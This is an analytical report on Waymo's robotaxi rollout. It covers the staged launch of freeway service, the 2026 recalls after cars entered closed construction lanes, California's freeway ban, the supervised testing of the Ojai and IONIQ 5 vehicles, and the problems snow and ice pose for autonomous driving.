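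After the launch, Waymo continued to limit who could use freeways, and said it would watch how the vehicles responded as it expanded. The Road to Autonomy suspects that the limit was instead due to a shortage, either of cars with suitable sensors or of cars in general. Waymo says it uses the same sensors on freeways and other roads, which makes the first kind of shortage less likely. A general shortage is more plausible, since Waymo had about 2,500 cars across five markets at the time, but freeway access could either ease or worsen it. Faster trips free a car sooner for its next passenger, while the new option to cross the whole Bay Area may encourage trips that keep it away for longer.

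### Shorter trials in Miami and Austin

After Waymo opened freeway service to the public in three areas, it extended the service to other areas faster. The table shows the time between the first driverless freeway trips for employees and the first for the public, or an upper limit where the exact dates are unpublished.

| Area | Before the public rode | Public freeway service | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
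| Phoenix | Driverless staff trips from early 2024 | 12 November 2025 | About 22 months |
| San Francisco Bay Area | Driverless staff trips from 12 August 2024 | 12 November 2025 | 15 months |
| Los Angeles | Driverless staff trips from late January 2025 | 12 November 2025 | Just over 9 months |
| Miami | No driverless testing on any road until 18 November 2025 | 16 April 2026 | Under 5 months |
| Austin | Specialists aboard in late April 2026 | By mid-November 2026 | Probably under 7 months |

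Miami's limit is based on when driverless testing began anywhere in the city, which Texas Public Radio (2025) dates to 18 November. *Waymo is now taking on riders in Miami* (Dahlberg, 2026) reported that the public service that opened in January did not use highways. WLRN's *Waymo is headed to the highway, and Miami is welcome to ride* (2026) reported that Waymo added roads including Interstate 95 and the Dolphin and Palmetto expressways in April. Riders again had to request access in the app.

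Austin shows that specialists could return even in a city with an established driverless service. Waymo's cars had been carrying the public there for just over a year when Shweta Shrivastava, a senior director at the company, described its freeway testing, which had specialists behind the wheel, in Axios' *What Waymo's future in Austin may look like* (2026). Austin was one of five areas with freeway rides by the time Waymo suspended them nationwide in November, Potter reported.

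Dallas was due to follow the same path. On 4 August 2026, Waymo said it would soon begin driverless testing on the city's freeways, and called this the last step before offering those routes to the public. The company had named Atlanta as a future freeway city in November 2025, but Atlanta was still not among the five cities a year later.

Waymo therefore kept at least some of the stages in later cities but seems to have spent less time on them. That is reasonable if most of the difficulty is in freeway driving itself. Waymo makes this argument in *Florida's New Way to Ride* (2026), which credits a "generalizable Driver" for the company's ability to move from one place to another.

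The argument is weaker for conditions that are new in a city. Waymo says it prepared for Florida's tropical downpours, which are unlike the fair weather Saripalli had in mind in Phoenix. In the example above, a wet road adds about 150 feet to the stopping distance at 65 miles per hour, and heavy rain can also make it harder for sensors to detect objects at that distance. In Miami, Waymo combined freeway speeds with this weather after a trial less than a quarter as long as the one in Phoenix.

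## Freeway construction zones and the return of specialists in 2026

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones in 2026 began in Phoenix, the city where it had run its longest freeway trial. On 11 April, five months after freeway rides opened to the public, a driverless Waymo there drove past ramp-closure signs and into a freeway construction zone. The same thing happened five times on 19 April. Between those dates, Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in Miami.

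The dates come from Waymo's chronology of the spring in a recall filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, even if the defect is in software and the manufacturer owns every affected car. The filing is the most detailed public record of what Waymo knew and when, though it is the company's version of events.

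### Two ways into a closed lane

The Phoenix closures were planned in advance, so Waymo could in principle have known about them before its cars set out. Its Field Safety Committee, an internal body that reviews events on the road, began meeting about them on 20 April. The committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved its awareness of closures and its response to them. Waymo does not state the extent of these restrictions in the filing, but its cars were driving on Bay Area freeways four weeks later.

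On 18 May, seven of those cars drove between the cones closing off the neighbouring lane and into a stretch with active construction. The Washington Times (2026) quotes Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of them, who recalled that "the lanes were kind of all merging" as his car approached. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a car that sped through a construction zone that month with a couple aboard and police in pursuit.

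The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again, this time until Waymo had found and dealt with the root causes. KGO's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reported that the cars kept running on ordinary streets. Waymo then recalled 3,871 fifth-generation driving systems, chosen because they could drive on freeways with nobody behind the wheel.

In the filing, Waymo attributed the problem to the system giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. A car with the wrong priorities may cross the cones even if it recognises the closure, because it rates something else, such as a truck drifting towards it, as the greater danger.

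Engineers can look for recognition failures by showing the system many recordings of cones and signs, but a fault in priorities may appear only when a closure and another hazard occur together. A system could pass every test of lane closures and every test of merges and still fail where a lane closes at a merge. Before the public launch, Waymo had studied both complex merges and construction on the shoulder. Slade's description suggests that his car encountered merging traffic and construction together.

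Engineers also cannot fix the priorities by simply forbidding cars to cross cones, because moving into an empty closed lane might be the best way to avoid a truck. If a road crew is in that lane, the same move could kill someone. Continuing at speed once inside the closed lane, which Waymo also described as part of the defect, is much harder to defend.

### The June remedy

Waymo's Safety Board, which approves its software releases, asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall a week later. The company started installing new software on 16 June, began resuming freeway operations on 25 June and finished updating its driverless cars by 29 June. "Freeway operations" could include trips without paying passengers, so public freeway rides may have returned later than 25 June.

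The filing that NHTSA received on 17 June only outlined the remedy. The agency's acknowledgement, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), described it as still under development, although Waymo later said installation had started the day before. The amended filing of 2 July is more specific. The table lists Waymo's changes and the situations each could still miss.

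| Change | What it could prevent | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Better recognition of freeway construction zones | Driving past signs or cones without noticing them | Closures that look unlike the ones Waymo studied |
| More weight on construction zones relative to other hazards | Crossing cones to avoid a lesser danger | Cases in which both dangers are serious |
| Lower speed when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone | Driving through at full speed | Any zone the car doesn't detect |
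| Better response to emergency vehicles in such a zone | Ignoring police among the cones | Police elsewhere on the freeway |
| Operational changes for planned closures | Sending a car into a closure that Waymo could have known about | Closures that crews set up without notice |
| More remote assistance after a car enters | A car that can't find its way out | The entry itself |

Several of these changes help only if the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. If the cars in May failed mainly because they didn't recognize construction zones, the slower speed and better response to police depend on Waymo having fixed that fault. The operational changes are a useful backup because they don't rely on the car detecting the zone.

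### What supported the restart

Waymo does not report test results or mention specialists in either version of the filing. Specialists probably did sit behind the wheel on freeways between the May halt and the June restart, since Waymo had them testing on Austin's freeways in late April and uses real driving to check its simulations. But this is an inference from the company's usual practice, and it doesn't show how many construction zones they drove through with the new software.

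The 37 days between the May halt and the restart were too short for ordinary driving to show that the remedy worked. The filing lists entries into closures on only three dates in the 188 days between the public launch and the halt, although it also mentions unspecified "other events". At that rate, the whole fleet could have driven on freeways as usual for those 37 days, without the remedy, and had about a 55% chance of avoiding a repeat.

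Waymo therefore needed evidence from tests aimed at the problem. It could replay the spring events in simulation, stage closures on a test track or send supervised cars to real work zones. It had described using all three methods before, and they can provide many examples in a few weeks. However, they work best on failures engineers already know about, which is a serious limitation for a fault that depends on combinations of hazards.

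The company evidently trusted the result, because it kept expanding its freeway service. It almost certainly opened Austin's freeways to the public after the restart.

### Eleven more events in the autumn

The remedy did not end the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo told NHTSA of eight events in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The new recall, 26E086, covers 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems, so the defect was not limited to cars with older sensors and computers.

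The 98 days without an entry between the restart and 1 October were some evidence that the new software had helped, but they were far from proof. By the same rough estimate as before, a fleet with no fix would have had about a 21% chance of going that long without an entry.

Entries were about as frequent in the autumn as in the spring. Waymo listed 13 in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The comparison is crude because each period starts and ends with an entry. Waymo was also restricting freeway driving for part of the spring and had a larger fleet in the autumn, so the rate per freeway mile may well have fallen. The June software may have prevented many entries, but it did not make them rare enough.

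The timing of the entries may explain why Waymo reacted differently. In May, seven cars entered closed lanes on one day, and the company restricted freeway driving the next day. In the autumn, eight events were spread over more than five weeks, and public freeway rides continued. Isolated mistakes in different places are easier to treat as separate bugs to fix, even when there are more of them.

### What changed on 6 November

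News reports give different accounts of a software update on 6 November. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) says the update Waymo finished on that date was for a separate recall, which the company filed on the same day as the freeway one. That recall concerns junctions where a police officer directs traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions and then something briefly blocked the officer from view.

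Wilkins, who quotes from the freeway filing, reports that Waymo also updated its software that day to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". The two accounts are compatible. Waymo completed its remedy for hand signals and took an interim step on closed lanes on the same date, possibly in the same release. It was still working on the final remedy for closed lanes when it filed the recall on 19 November.

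The phrase "reduce exposure" suggests that the update was meant to keep cars away from closures rather than improve how they handled them. If so, it failed at the easier task on 9 November, when three cars entered lanes coned off for construction.

The California DMV described a very similar event but gave a different date. It said that three Waymos drove into a construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. If both dates are right, those cars belong to the earlier group of eight, and three others drove into a construction zone four days later. If both accounts describe the same three cars, either the DMV or Waymo has the date wrong. Either way, Waymo's own filing lists three entries after the update.

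### California's order

The DMV also cited an event on 6 November, when a Waymo tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. The officers were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. Rivers writes that the Waymo drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

Neither Waymo's June remedy nor its two November recalls clearly covers this case, a traffic break made by a rolling line of patrol cars. The June remedy improved the response to emergency vehicles only for cars that detect they may be in a construction zone, but a traffic break can happen anywhere on a freeway. Claims Journal describes one November recall as dealing with closed freeway lanes and the other with hand signals at junctions.

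On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways, though it did not announce the order until 17 November. Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesman, called the service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering zones where people and equipment were working. Paoletto (2026) adds in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the department reached this view despite the corrective actions and restrictions already in place.

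Waymo stopped public freeway rides in all its markets on the day the order took effect. Potter notes that this was the company's second freeway halt in California that year. According to the filing, Waymo's own committee imposed the May halt, whereas the November halt coincided with a state order. It is therefore unclear whether Waymo would have stopped in November without the order, although it went further than California required.

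### Why specialists stayed on the freeway

Waymo kept testing on freeways after it suspended driverless rides there in November. It told the Associated Press that it was "continuing freeway testing with trained autonomous specialists behind the wheel", according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). The word "continuing" implies that Waymo was already running supervised tests while customers were riding without a driver.

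The law explains only part of Waymo's return to supervision. In California, Waymo had little choice, because the order banned driverless tests as well as driverless rides. The order did not apply in Arizona, Florida or Texas, where Waymo might have kept running driverless cars for employees only. Waymo referred to specialists instead, and Rivers says the interim remedy for the whole recalled fleet was to remove the cars' ability to use freeways.

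The hazard is a better explanation. Road workers were the people most at risk in these events, and a specialist who can steer or brake helps protect them, while limiting rides to employees does not.

Driving into a closed lane is also a mistake that a person can often catch. Suppose a specialist sees the cones from 600 feet away while the car is traveling at 65 miles per hour. The car would reach them in a little over six seconds, and it needs about 293 feet to stop on a dry road, including a second for the specialist to react. The specialist can therefore watch the system for about three seconds and still stop short of the cones. A remote assistant would probably be too late, even if the car sent a request for help.

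Supervision also lets a test crew seek out lane closures where road crews are working, which would be reckless with nobody behind the wheel. If a car in ordinary service passed a closed lane once every 2,000 freeway miles, it would need 5 million miles to pass 2,500 of them. A test crew that planned its routes around each night's closures and passed one every 20 miles would need only 50,000. These figures are invented, but they show how Waymo could learn more about closures from a modest supervised programme than from months of carrying passengers.

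A crew can plan routes only through roadworks that are scheduled. To see how the system handles a traffic break or a lane that workers have just closed after a crash, Waymo has to stage the event on a test track, rely on simulation or wait for one to happen. If the specialist brakes as soon as the cones appear, Waymo also has to simulate what the system would have done next. That is easier when Waymo only needs to know whether the car would have crossed a line of cones than when the car was also reacting to a truck.

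### Why city streets stayed driverless

Waymo kept its city service driverless throughout, although its cars also encounter cones and closed lanes on city streets. In its filings, Waymo treats the defect as a freeway problem. That is plausible for the fault in priorities, since the system was weighing construction zones against other freeway hazards, but it is less obvious for the fault in recognition, because Waymo uses the same software and sensors on both kinds of road.

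Lower speeds on city streets are the best argument for the distinction. A car that detects a closure late is more likely to stop in time there, and a crash would probably do less harm. Waymo could settle the matter by publishing how often its cars enter closed lanes on city streets. Its spring filing does not give that figure.

Waymo handled its two recalls of 19 November differently. The fault with hand signals had led to a collision, and Waymo dealt with it through a software update without halting its city service. The freeway fault had caused no collision, but Waymo withdrew its freeway service. This is reasonable if Waymo based its decision on how bad the next event could be and whether it had a finished remedy, rather than on the number of past crashes. The state's order also left it no choice in California.

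However, a repeated failure doesn't always bring supervision back. In November, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether an earlier Waymo update had failed to stop the company's cars from passing stopped school buses. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. As in the freeway case, the behaviour continued after a software fix, but Waymo kept its driverless cars on city streets. Leaving city streets would mean losing its whole business rather than just some fast routes, and that difference probably influenced its decisions.

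### No collisions or injuries

Waymo responded to the DMV that the recent encounters on Highway 101 involved no collisions or injuries. The same was true in the spring, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*. Wilkins reports that a spokesperson also called the recalls "standard steps" in refining the system as it moves into more complex driving environments.

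Waymo listed 24 entries into construction closures across the two recalls, and none caused harm. This is weak evidence of safety. If each entry had carried a 12% chance of a crash, all 24 would still have ended safely about 5% of the time, so the record is consistent with a risk per entry that nobody would accept near a road crew. The evidence is weaker still because several cars entered the same closures and faced much the same conditions.

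The 11 entries would be easier to judge if we knew how many closures the cars handled correctly. If the fleet had passed 1,000 closed freeway lanes a day during the 40 days of the autumn events, for example, 11 entries would be about one in 3,600. That rate would be impressive for many driving tasks, but whether it would be good enough here depends on how often workers are behind the cones and how often human drivers make the same mistake.

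Rivers also mentions Waymo's claim that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Even if this is true, the overall figure is of little use to a regulator assessing construction zones, because closed freeway lanes make up too small a share of the fleet's driving to affect it much. The DMV restricted one part of the operating domain and left the rest of the permit in force, which is a sensible response to a system that does well overall and badly in one place.

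### What Waymo has to show

Groveman told the Associated Press that the DMV's restrictions will stay until Waymo shows that it has taken "effective corrective actions" on the faults that led to them. He did not give a number of miles, a maximum rate of entries or a minimum time with specialists aboard. That leaves the department free to judge the evidence as a whole, but outsiders can't tell how close Waymo is to meeting the condition.

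The condition is still stricter than anything in NHTSA's June letter. The agency acknowledged Waymo's recall and reminded the company to submit eight quarterly reports followed by three annual ones, but it did not require Waymo to show that the software worked before its cars returned to freeways. Waymo installed the remedy and began to return within nine days.

Reports of the freeway recall give no date for the remedy or for the return of public rides, and on 30 November Rivers wrote that Waymo was still working on a fix. In California, the company will have to persuade the DMV before it can take the specialists out of its freeway cars. The order does not apply in Phoenix, Miami or Austin, where Waymo could restart driverless freeway trips sooner than in California.

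## New vehicles: the Zeekr-built Ojai and the Hyundai IONIQ 5

When Waymo brings a new vehicle to streets where it already runs without drivers, the vehicle changes but the traffic and weather stay the same. In 2026 it was doing this with the Ojai, an electric van built by the Chinese carmaker Zeekr, and the IONIQ 5, an electric crossover from Hyundai. Both use the sixth-generation Waymo Driver, and both started with a trained employee behind the wheel, while the older Jaguar I-PACE continued to carry passengers without one.

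### The car, the sensors and the software

A new robotaxi may have a new base car, new sensors and computers, and new software. These changes often arrive together, but each undermines a different part of the evidence from the earlier vehicle.

The base car determines where the sensors go, and a small shift in position can change how much of the road they see. If a roof sensor sits 2 metres above the road, and the roof edge to one side is 1 metre away and 20 centimetres lower, the sensor can't see the road surface within 10 metres on that side. If the mount on another car is 10 centimetres taller, that distance falls to 7 metres. Sensors lower on the body can fill the gap, but their positions also depend on the bodywork.

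Brakes and steering also differ from car to car. The stopping distances given earlier are for a car that slows by 7 metres per second every second on a dry road. A car that slows by only 6.5 needs about 4 more feet to stop from 35 miles per hour and 15 more feet from 65. If the software is still set for the old brakes, it will leave gaps that are slightly too short, especially at high speed. Engineers can measure these differences on a test track in days, so they are a poor reason for months of supervision on public roads.

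Backup systems are hard to judge from ordinary driving. When Waymo announced its partnership with Hyundai in 2024, it said the IONIQ 5 would have redundant hardware. Popa (2026), in *Hyundai's answer to the EV slowdown*, lists redundant steering and braking. A driverless car needs a second braking system because nobody is there to press the pedal if the first one fails. Such failures are so rare that a supervised fleet might drive for months without seeing one, so engineers have to cause them deliberately to test the backups.

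Door design can also affect safety. An ordinary door swings into the path of passing cyclists. A sliding door avoids this, but it can close on a passenger's arm. If a passenger leaves a driverless car's door open, a powered door can shut itself. The first driverless trips test the doors better than trips with a specialist aboard, because the specialist can deal with a stuck door.

New sensors can make earlier evidence about perception unreliable. Perception is the part of the software that turns camera images and other signals into a list of objects. A test showing that the system recognises nearly every pedestrian evaluates the software together with the sensors that supplied the data. Different cameras produce images with different detail, colour and noise, and the same software may do worse or better with them. Engineers can blur an old recording to imitate a weaker camera, but they can't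 add detail that the old camera never captured.

Evidence about how to behave in traffic should still apply much better after a change of sensors. Once the system has detected a cyclist 20 metres ahead who is drifting left, how the car should respond hardly depends on which camera detected her.

New software can in principle alter any part of the car's behaviour. It is also the easiest of the three changes to test without driving, because engineers can run it on recordings from the fleet's existing sensors. Waymo kept its driverless cars running on city streets while it updated them in June 2026 to fix the construction-zone fault.

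| What changes | Old evidence it can undermine | Evidence that probably survives | Quickest way to replace what is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base car | Blind spots, stopping distances, steering response, backups, doors | How other road users behave | Track tests, deliberate faults, recordings from the new sensor positions |
| Sensors and computers | Recognition of objects, range, performance with a dirty or broken sensor | Decisions once the system knows what is around it | Recordings made with the new sensors |
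| Software | Potentially any decision | Measurements of the hardware | Replaying recordings in simulation |

In August 2024, Waymo wrote that its sixth-generation system learns from the whole fleet, including vehicles with earlier hardware, and that this "drastically reduces the miles needed to train and validate" its underlying models. This is plausible for behaviour in traffic, but Waymo published no figures for the miles saved. Vehicles that share software can also share its faults, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a recall filing from Waymo about flooded roads, covers both the fifth and sixth generations.

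### Fewer cameras and fewer spares

The sixth-generation system has far fewer sensors than the one on the I-PACE. Lidar measures distance with laser light, and radar uses radio waves.

| | Fifth generation | Sixth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 29 | 13 |
| Lidars | 5 | 4 |
| Radars | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 40 | 23 |

These totals fit the 42% cut in sensors that Quartz (2026) reported, citing the electric-vehicle site Electrek. InsideEVs' *Waymo's Wild-Looking Chinese Van Is Ready For Prime Time* gives 16 cameras instead of 13. That is probably a mistake, because Waymo says the new system uses less than half as many cameras as the old one, which had 29.

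Waymo attributes the cut to the new cameras' 17-megapixel resolution, which lets it use fewer cameras than it would need with 5- or 8-megapixel models. It says the sensors have overlapping views and a range of up to 500 metres, which is about 17 seconds of driving at 65 miles per hour. It has also moved more of the processing onto chips it designed and changed the lidar to reduce distortion near highly reflective signs.

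With fewer cameras, each one matters more. If mud covers one, the car loses one of 13 instead of one of 29. Waymo says that cleaning systems keep the cameras clear and that lidar and radar fill in when a camera's view is limited. Lidar and radar can detect a pedestrian or a parked truck without the camera, but they can't tell a red light from a green one, so the car needs another camera that can see the traffic light. The old fleet's mileage, driven with 29 cameras, can't show how well the other 12 cameras make up for a blocked one.

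Vehicles in the same generation can also differ. Waymo says it can swap parts to suit each place, for example by changing how the sensors are cleaned in colder cities, so some of the evidence may apply to only one version of the hardware.

### From test van to public service

When Waymo presented its sixth-generation hardware in August 2024, it had driven the system for thousands of miles on real roads and millions more in simulation. According to InsideEVs, the new vehicles had safety drivers in the front seat on public roads until early 2026.

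In February 2026, Waymo announced that the Ojai would begin driving with nobody behind the wheel. At first only employees and their guests could ride, and InsideEVs reported that the trips would start in San Francisco and Los Angeles.

In May, Waymo's *Same Driver, new vehicle* announced the first public Ojai trips, free and open to selected riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities* (Washenko, 2026) reported the full opening there on 19 August.

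The Ojai therefore carried only employees and their guests for three to four months, then selected members of the public for about three more. In Phoenix, employees rode on freeways for about 22 months before customers could. The difference makes sense if city streets were the easier problem, since the Ojai was joining a service that already ran in all three cities. Waymo had also gained years of practice at launching driverless services by then, so the vehicle doesn't explain all of the difference.

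Waymo explained the later stages mostly in terms of comfort. It wanted to "refine the rider experience" during the employee trips and to collect feedback during the first public ones. Electrek's *Waymo starts offering rides in new Ojai robotaxi with 6th-gen Driver* describes the van as the company's first purpose-built robotaxi. Its flat floor, sliding doors and large screens give riders a lot to comment on. Collecting feedback is a good reason to admit riders gradually, but it doesn't require a specialist behind the wheel, so it can't explain the supervised driving before February.

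By October, Waymo (2026) was testing a silver Ojai on the road. It announced changes only to the paint and interior, including new seats, carpeted flooring and a wireless phone charger. These changes should not affect how the van drives, so the tests may have been little more than checks on vehicles from a new production run. Waymo did not say whether specialists were aboard.

### Did Waymo do it in half the time?

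When Waymo presented the new system in August 2024, it said its simulation results showed "promising indications" that it was on track to operate without a human behind the wheel "in about half the time". The company did not say what it was comparing this with, or when that time began.

Waymo unveiled its fifth-generation system in March 2020 and gave employees their first driverless rides with it in San Francisco in March 2022, about 25 months later. Half that time would have made the sixth generation driverless by about September 2025, but it took until February 2026, or about 18 months. By this measure, Waymo cut the time by a little over a quarter, short of the forecast half.

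A different starting point could change the answer. Waymo chose when to show the sixth-generation system to the public, and the system was already on the road by then. If Waymo's forecast counted from the first supervised mile, outsiders can't check it.

The sixth generation reached the public faster than the fifth. In San Francisco, the Ojai was open to every rider 24 months after Waymo unveiled the sixth-generation system. The fifth-generation I-PACE was still open only to a limited group there in August 2023, 41 months after its system was unveiled. But the I-PACE was Waymo's first driverless car in San Francisco, while the Ojai arrived after the city had years of experience with the service. Most of the gain may have come from the city and its regulators rather than from the hardware.

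The missed forecast was based on simulation. Simulated miles can show that the software drives well with the new sensors, but they don't show how long it will take to get a new van ready for production or to confirm the results on real roads. The delay is therefore weak evidence that the simulations were wrong about safety, and better evidence that good simulation results are a poor way to predict when the specialist will leave the car.

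### What the IONIQ 5 shows about the base car

Waymo changed both the base car and the sensors with the Ojai, so we can't tell from its supervised stage which change made supervision necessary. The IONIQ 5 makes the two effects easier to separate. *Waymo's Hyundai Ioniq 5 Robotaxis Hit The Road For Testing* (Levin, 2025) lists the same 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars as on the Ojai. The Ojai had been running without a specialist for about five months when one first supervised the system in a Hyundai.

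| Stage | Ojai | IONIQ 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Manual driving on public roads | Before the supervised tests, if Waymo followed its usual order | From 11 November 2025, in San Francisco |
| System drives, specialist behind the wheel | Until early 2026 | Announced 8 July 2026 |
| Driverless, employees and guests | February 2026 | Not announced by early December 2026 |
| Selected public riders | From May 2026 | |
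| All riders in three cities | 19 August 2026 | |

Waymo began road tests of the IONIQ 5 by late 2025, as it had promised. InsideEVs later wrote that both new vehicles had been on public roads with safety drivers by February 2026. The people in the Hyundais must have been driving manually, though, because Waymo's system did not start driving them until the summer.

Waymo said in its July announcement that the present stage is meant to validate the technology for driverless operation. The company had therefore decided that a good record with the same generation of sensors in another vehicle was not enough to let the Hyundai operate without a specialist. This is the clearest evidence that a new base car alone is enough to bring the specialist back.

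This is an imperfect experiment because some of the software may have changed along with the car. Waymo says it can "reconfigure our sensors and generalize our AI" to suit each vehicle. The sensors also sit in different places on a crossover and a tall van, so in practice changing the base car changes what they detect, even if every part is identical.

California law can explain why Waymo has to supervise the Hyundai there at all, but not why the company was apparently still doing so five months later. The state requires most companies to drive 25,000 supervised miles with a new model, and 20 cars driving 100 miles a day would cover that distance in under two weeks.

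The supply of cars may explain more. Hyundai told investors in August that it would deliver the first Waymo robotaxis in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to the Chinese site 新浪汽车 (Sina Auto, 2026). Popa said the first cars "not meant purely for testing" were due a little earlier. Until those cars arrived, Waymo had few Hyundais to put into service, so it had little to gain from removing the specialists quickly. The eight months of manual driving could also reflect a shortage of cars or engineers' time as much as any technical difficulty.

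Still, both stages can produce useful evidence. While a person drives, the car can record data from the sensors in their new positions. Engineers can then run the software on those recordings and check whether it detects every pedestrian, without the risk of letting it drive. Supervised operation lets them observe how the car responds when the system steers and brakes, and how other people react to it, which they can't learn from the recordings.

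Waymo's planned scale makes this caution easier to defend. According to Popa, Hyundai's chief executive said the company would build "tens of thousands" of these cars for Waymo. A blind spot that would be a small problem in a test fleet of 20 could, in 20,000 cars, injure people in many cities before engineers traced the cause. A few months of supervision are a small burden by comparison, especially when the older cars can keep earning money in the meantime.

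Motional, Hyundai's own robotaxi company, already runs the IONIQ 5 without a driver. Dnistran reported in December, in *Hyundai's Robotaxi Service Is Now Fully Driverless*, that Motional had started paid driverless rides in Las Vegas after several years of testing. This shows that the model can be used for driverless service, but Waymo can learn very little from it about its own system, because Motional uses different sensors and software.

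If most of the Ojai's wait was due to its new sensors, the IONIQ 5 should need much less than 18 months of supervised driving. If it needs about as long, the time saved by reusing the sensors on a second vehicle would look small. That would be bad news for Waymo, which wants many kinds of car. Levin quotes Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, as planning "tiers of products", with a smaller vehicle for Europe. *Waymo Is Turning Toyota's Electric SUV Into A Driverless Robotaxi* (Furlong, 2026) reports that Waymo will also test and validate a Toyota bZ4X, starting in Japan. Both the base car and the country will be new, so a long supervised stage there would again be hard to attribute to the vehicle.

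### From the Chrysler Pacifica to the Jaguar I-PACE

Waymo had changed vehicles before. Its first public driverless service, in the suburbs of Phoenix, used Chrysler Pacifica minivans, which Waymo later phased out in favour of the I-PACE. In San Francisco, members of the public rode in the I-PACE with specialists aboard before employees took the first driverless trips. The Phoenix service stayed driverless throughout.

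The I-PACE followed the same pattern as the Ojai, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of a new vehicle because the city was new too. San Francisco's dense traffic would have been a good reason to use specialists even if Waymo had brought its old minivans. The I-PACE also introduced Waymo's fifth-generation sensors.

Dolgov, the other co-chief executive, said in Waymo's announcement of those trips that the company's main focus was a driver whose performance would "transfer well between geographies and product lines". He credited earlier experience with letting Waymo deploy the fifth generation "quickly and with confidence" in San Francisco. The supervised stage is compatible with his account, because experience can shorten the work of proving a new car safe without removing the need for it. The shorter interval for the sixth generation is consistent with that. But Waymo kept a person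 behind the wheel both times, which suggests that it didn't trust the transfer enough to skip supervised testing.

### The Ojai and freeways

The I-PACE's permission to use freeways did not carry over to the Ojai. When Waymo began driverless trips in the Ojai in February 2026, its I-PACEs had been taking the public onto freeways for three months. Waymo's filing with NHTSA on freeway construction zones covers only its fifth-generation driving system, and in it Waymo states that the systems left out "are not capable of driverless freeway operation".

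The filing on flooded roads lists sixth-generation systems among those on vehicles capable of driverless operation on 20 April, so that phrase can't mean that the sixth generation wasn't driverless anywhere. The Ojai could therefore drive itself on city streets that spring, but it still had to qualify separately for freeways.

Waymo has not explained the restriction. The new hardware was probably not the reason, because the company advertises its lidar as better at seeing through heavy spray on freeways. But Waymo had driven its millions of freeway miles with employees and guests before the Ojai carried anyone without a driver. It couldn't learn from those miles how the van brakes at 65 miles per hour or how far ahead its 13 cameras recognise a stopped car. After the trouble with construction zones that spring, Waymo also had reason to keep another kind of vehicle off freeways until it had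 repaired the software.

The restriction would have made little difference to the first public riders, because the freeway halt lasted until 25 June. After that, a San Francisco passenger might have got a freeway route in an I-PACE but a slower one in an Ojai.

The Ojai had probably qualified by the autumn. The November recall over closed freeway lanes covers both generations, and Rivers reports that it appears to include Waymo's whole self-driving fleet. Waymo may have recalled the sixth-generation systems only because they ran the same software, so the recall doesn't prove that any Ojai was using freeways without a driver. If some were, they had been doing so for less than five months when Waymo withdrew from freeways everywhere.

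## Snow, ice and flooded roads

Waymo designed its sixth-generation system partly for hard winters. Snow differs from a freeway or a new van because Waymo can't choose when its cars encounter it. A company can keep its cars off freeways by changing a map, but a car that sets out on a dry street may be driving on snow ten minutes later.

### What snow does to a driverless car

In Westword's *Will Denver's Snowless Winter Affect Waymo's Rollout?*, Frances Zhu, a professor at the Colorado School of Mines, said that snow, ice and slush can stick to sensor housings and "blind or degrade performance". Falling snow also reflects some of a lidar's laser pulses, producing false points close to the car and fewer returns from objects farther away. Radar is less affected because most of its longer waves pass through the flakes, but it gives a coarser picture.

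Snow on the ground hides lane markings. A Waymo can still work out where it is by comparing its lidar measurements with a stored map, as Raj Rajamani of the University of Minnesota explained in MPR News' *Waymo is coming to Minneapolis* (2025). But after a storm, drivers often follow tyre tracks that straddle two lanes, and a plough may have left a snowbank where the map shows a kerb. A car that kept exactly to its mapped lane could conflict with the traffic around it.

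Partly hidden signs are also a problem. The safety researcher Philip Koopman told Hawkins (2025), in *Is Waymo ready for winter?*, that a person can recognise a stop sign from a third of it, but a machine-learning system may not unless its training included such examples.

Finally, the tyres lose grip. Once the brakes act, a car on a level road needs this distance to stop:

d = v²/(2μg)

Here v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 metres per second squared) and μ is the coefficient of friction between the tyres and the road. A car travelling at 25 miles per hour (11.2 metres per second) stops in 9 metres (30 feet) on dry asphalt, where μ is about 0.7. On ice, where μ can fall to 0.1, it needs 64 metres (209 feet). To stop within 30 feet on that ice, it could go no faster than about 9 miles per hour. On an equally icy downhill slope of one in ten, it couldn't stop at all.

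The system therefore has to estimate grip before it needs to brake. Waymo says in *Creating an all-weather Driver* (October 2025) that its software can tell snow, slush and ice from normal road, and that the car adjusts its speed and braking when it detects low traction. Judging the surface by sight gives early warning but can be wrong, and Zhu calls black ice "nearly invisible even to advanced sensors". Detecting tyre slip is more reliable, but it works only once the car is already on the ice.

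Robert Chen, Waymo's product lead for weather, told Hawkins that when a car encounters a slippery patch, it sends the patch's location to the rest of the fleet. This protects the cars that come later, but not the first one.

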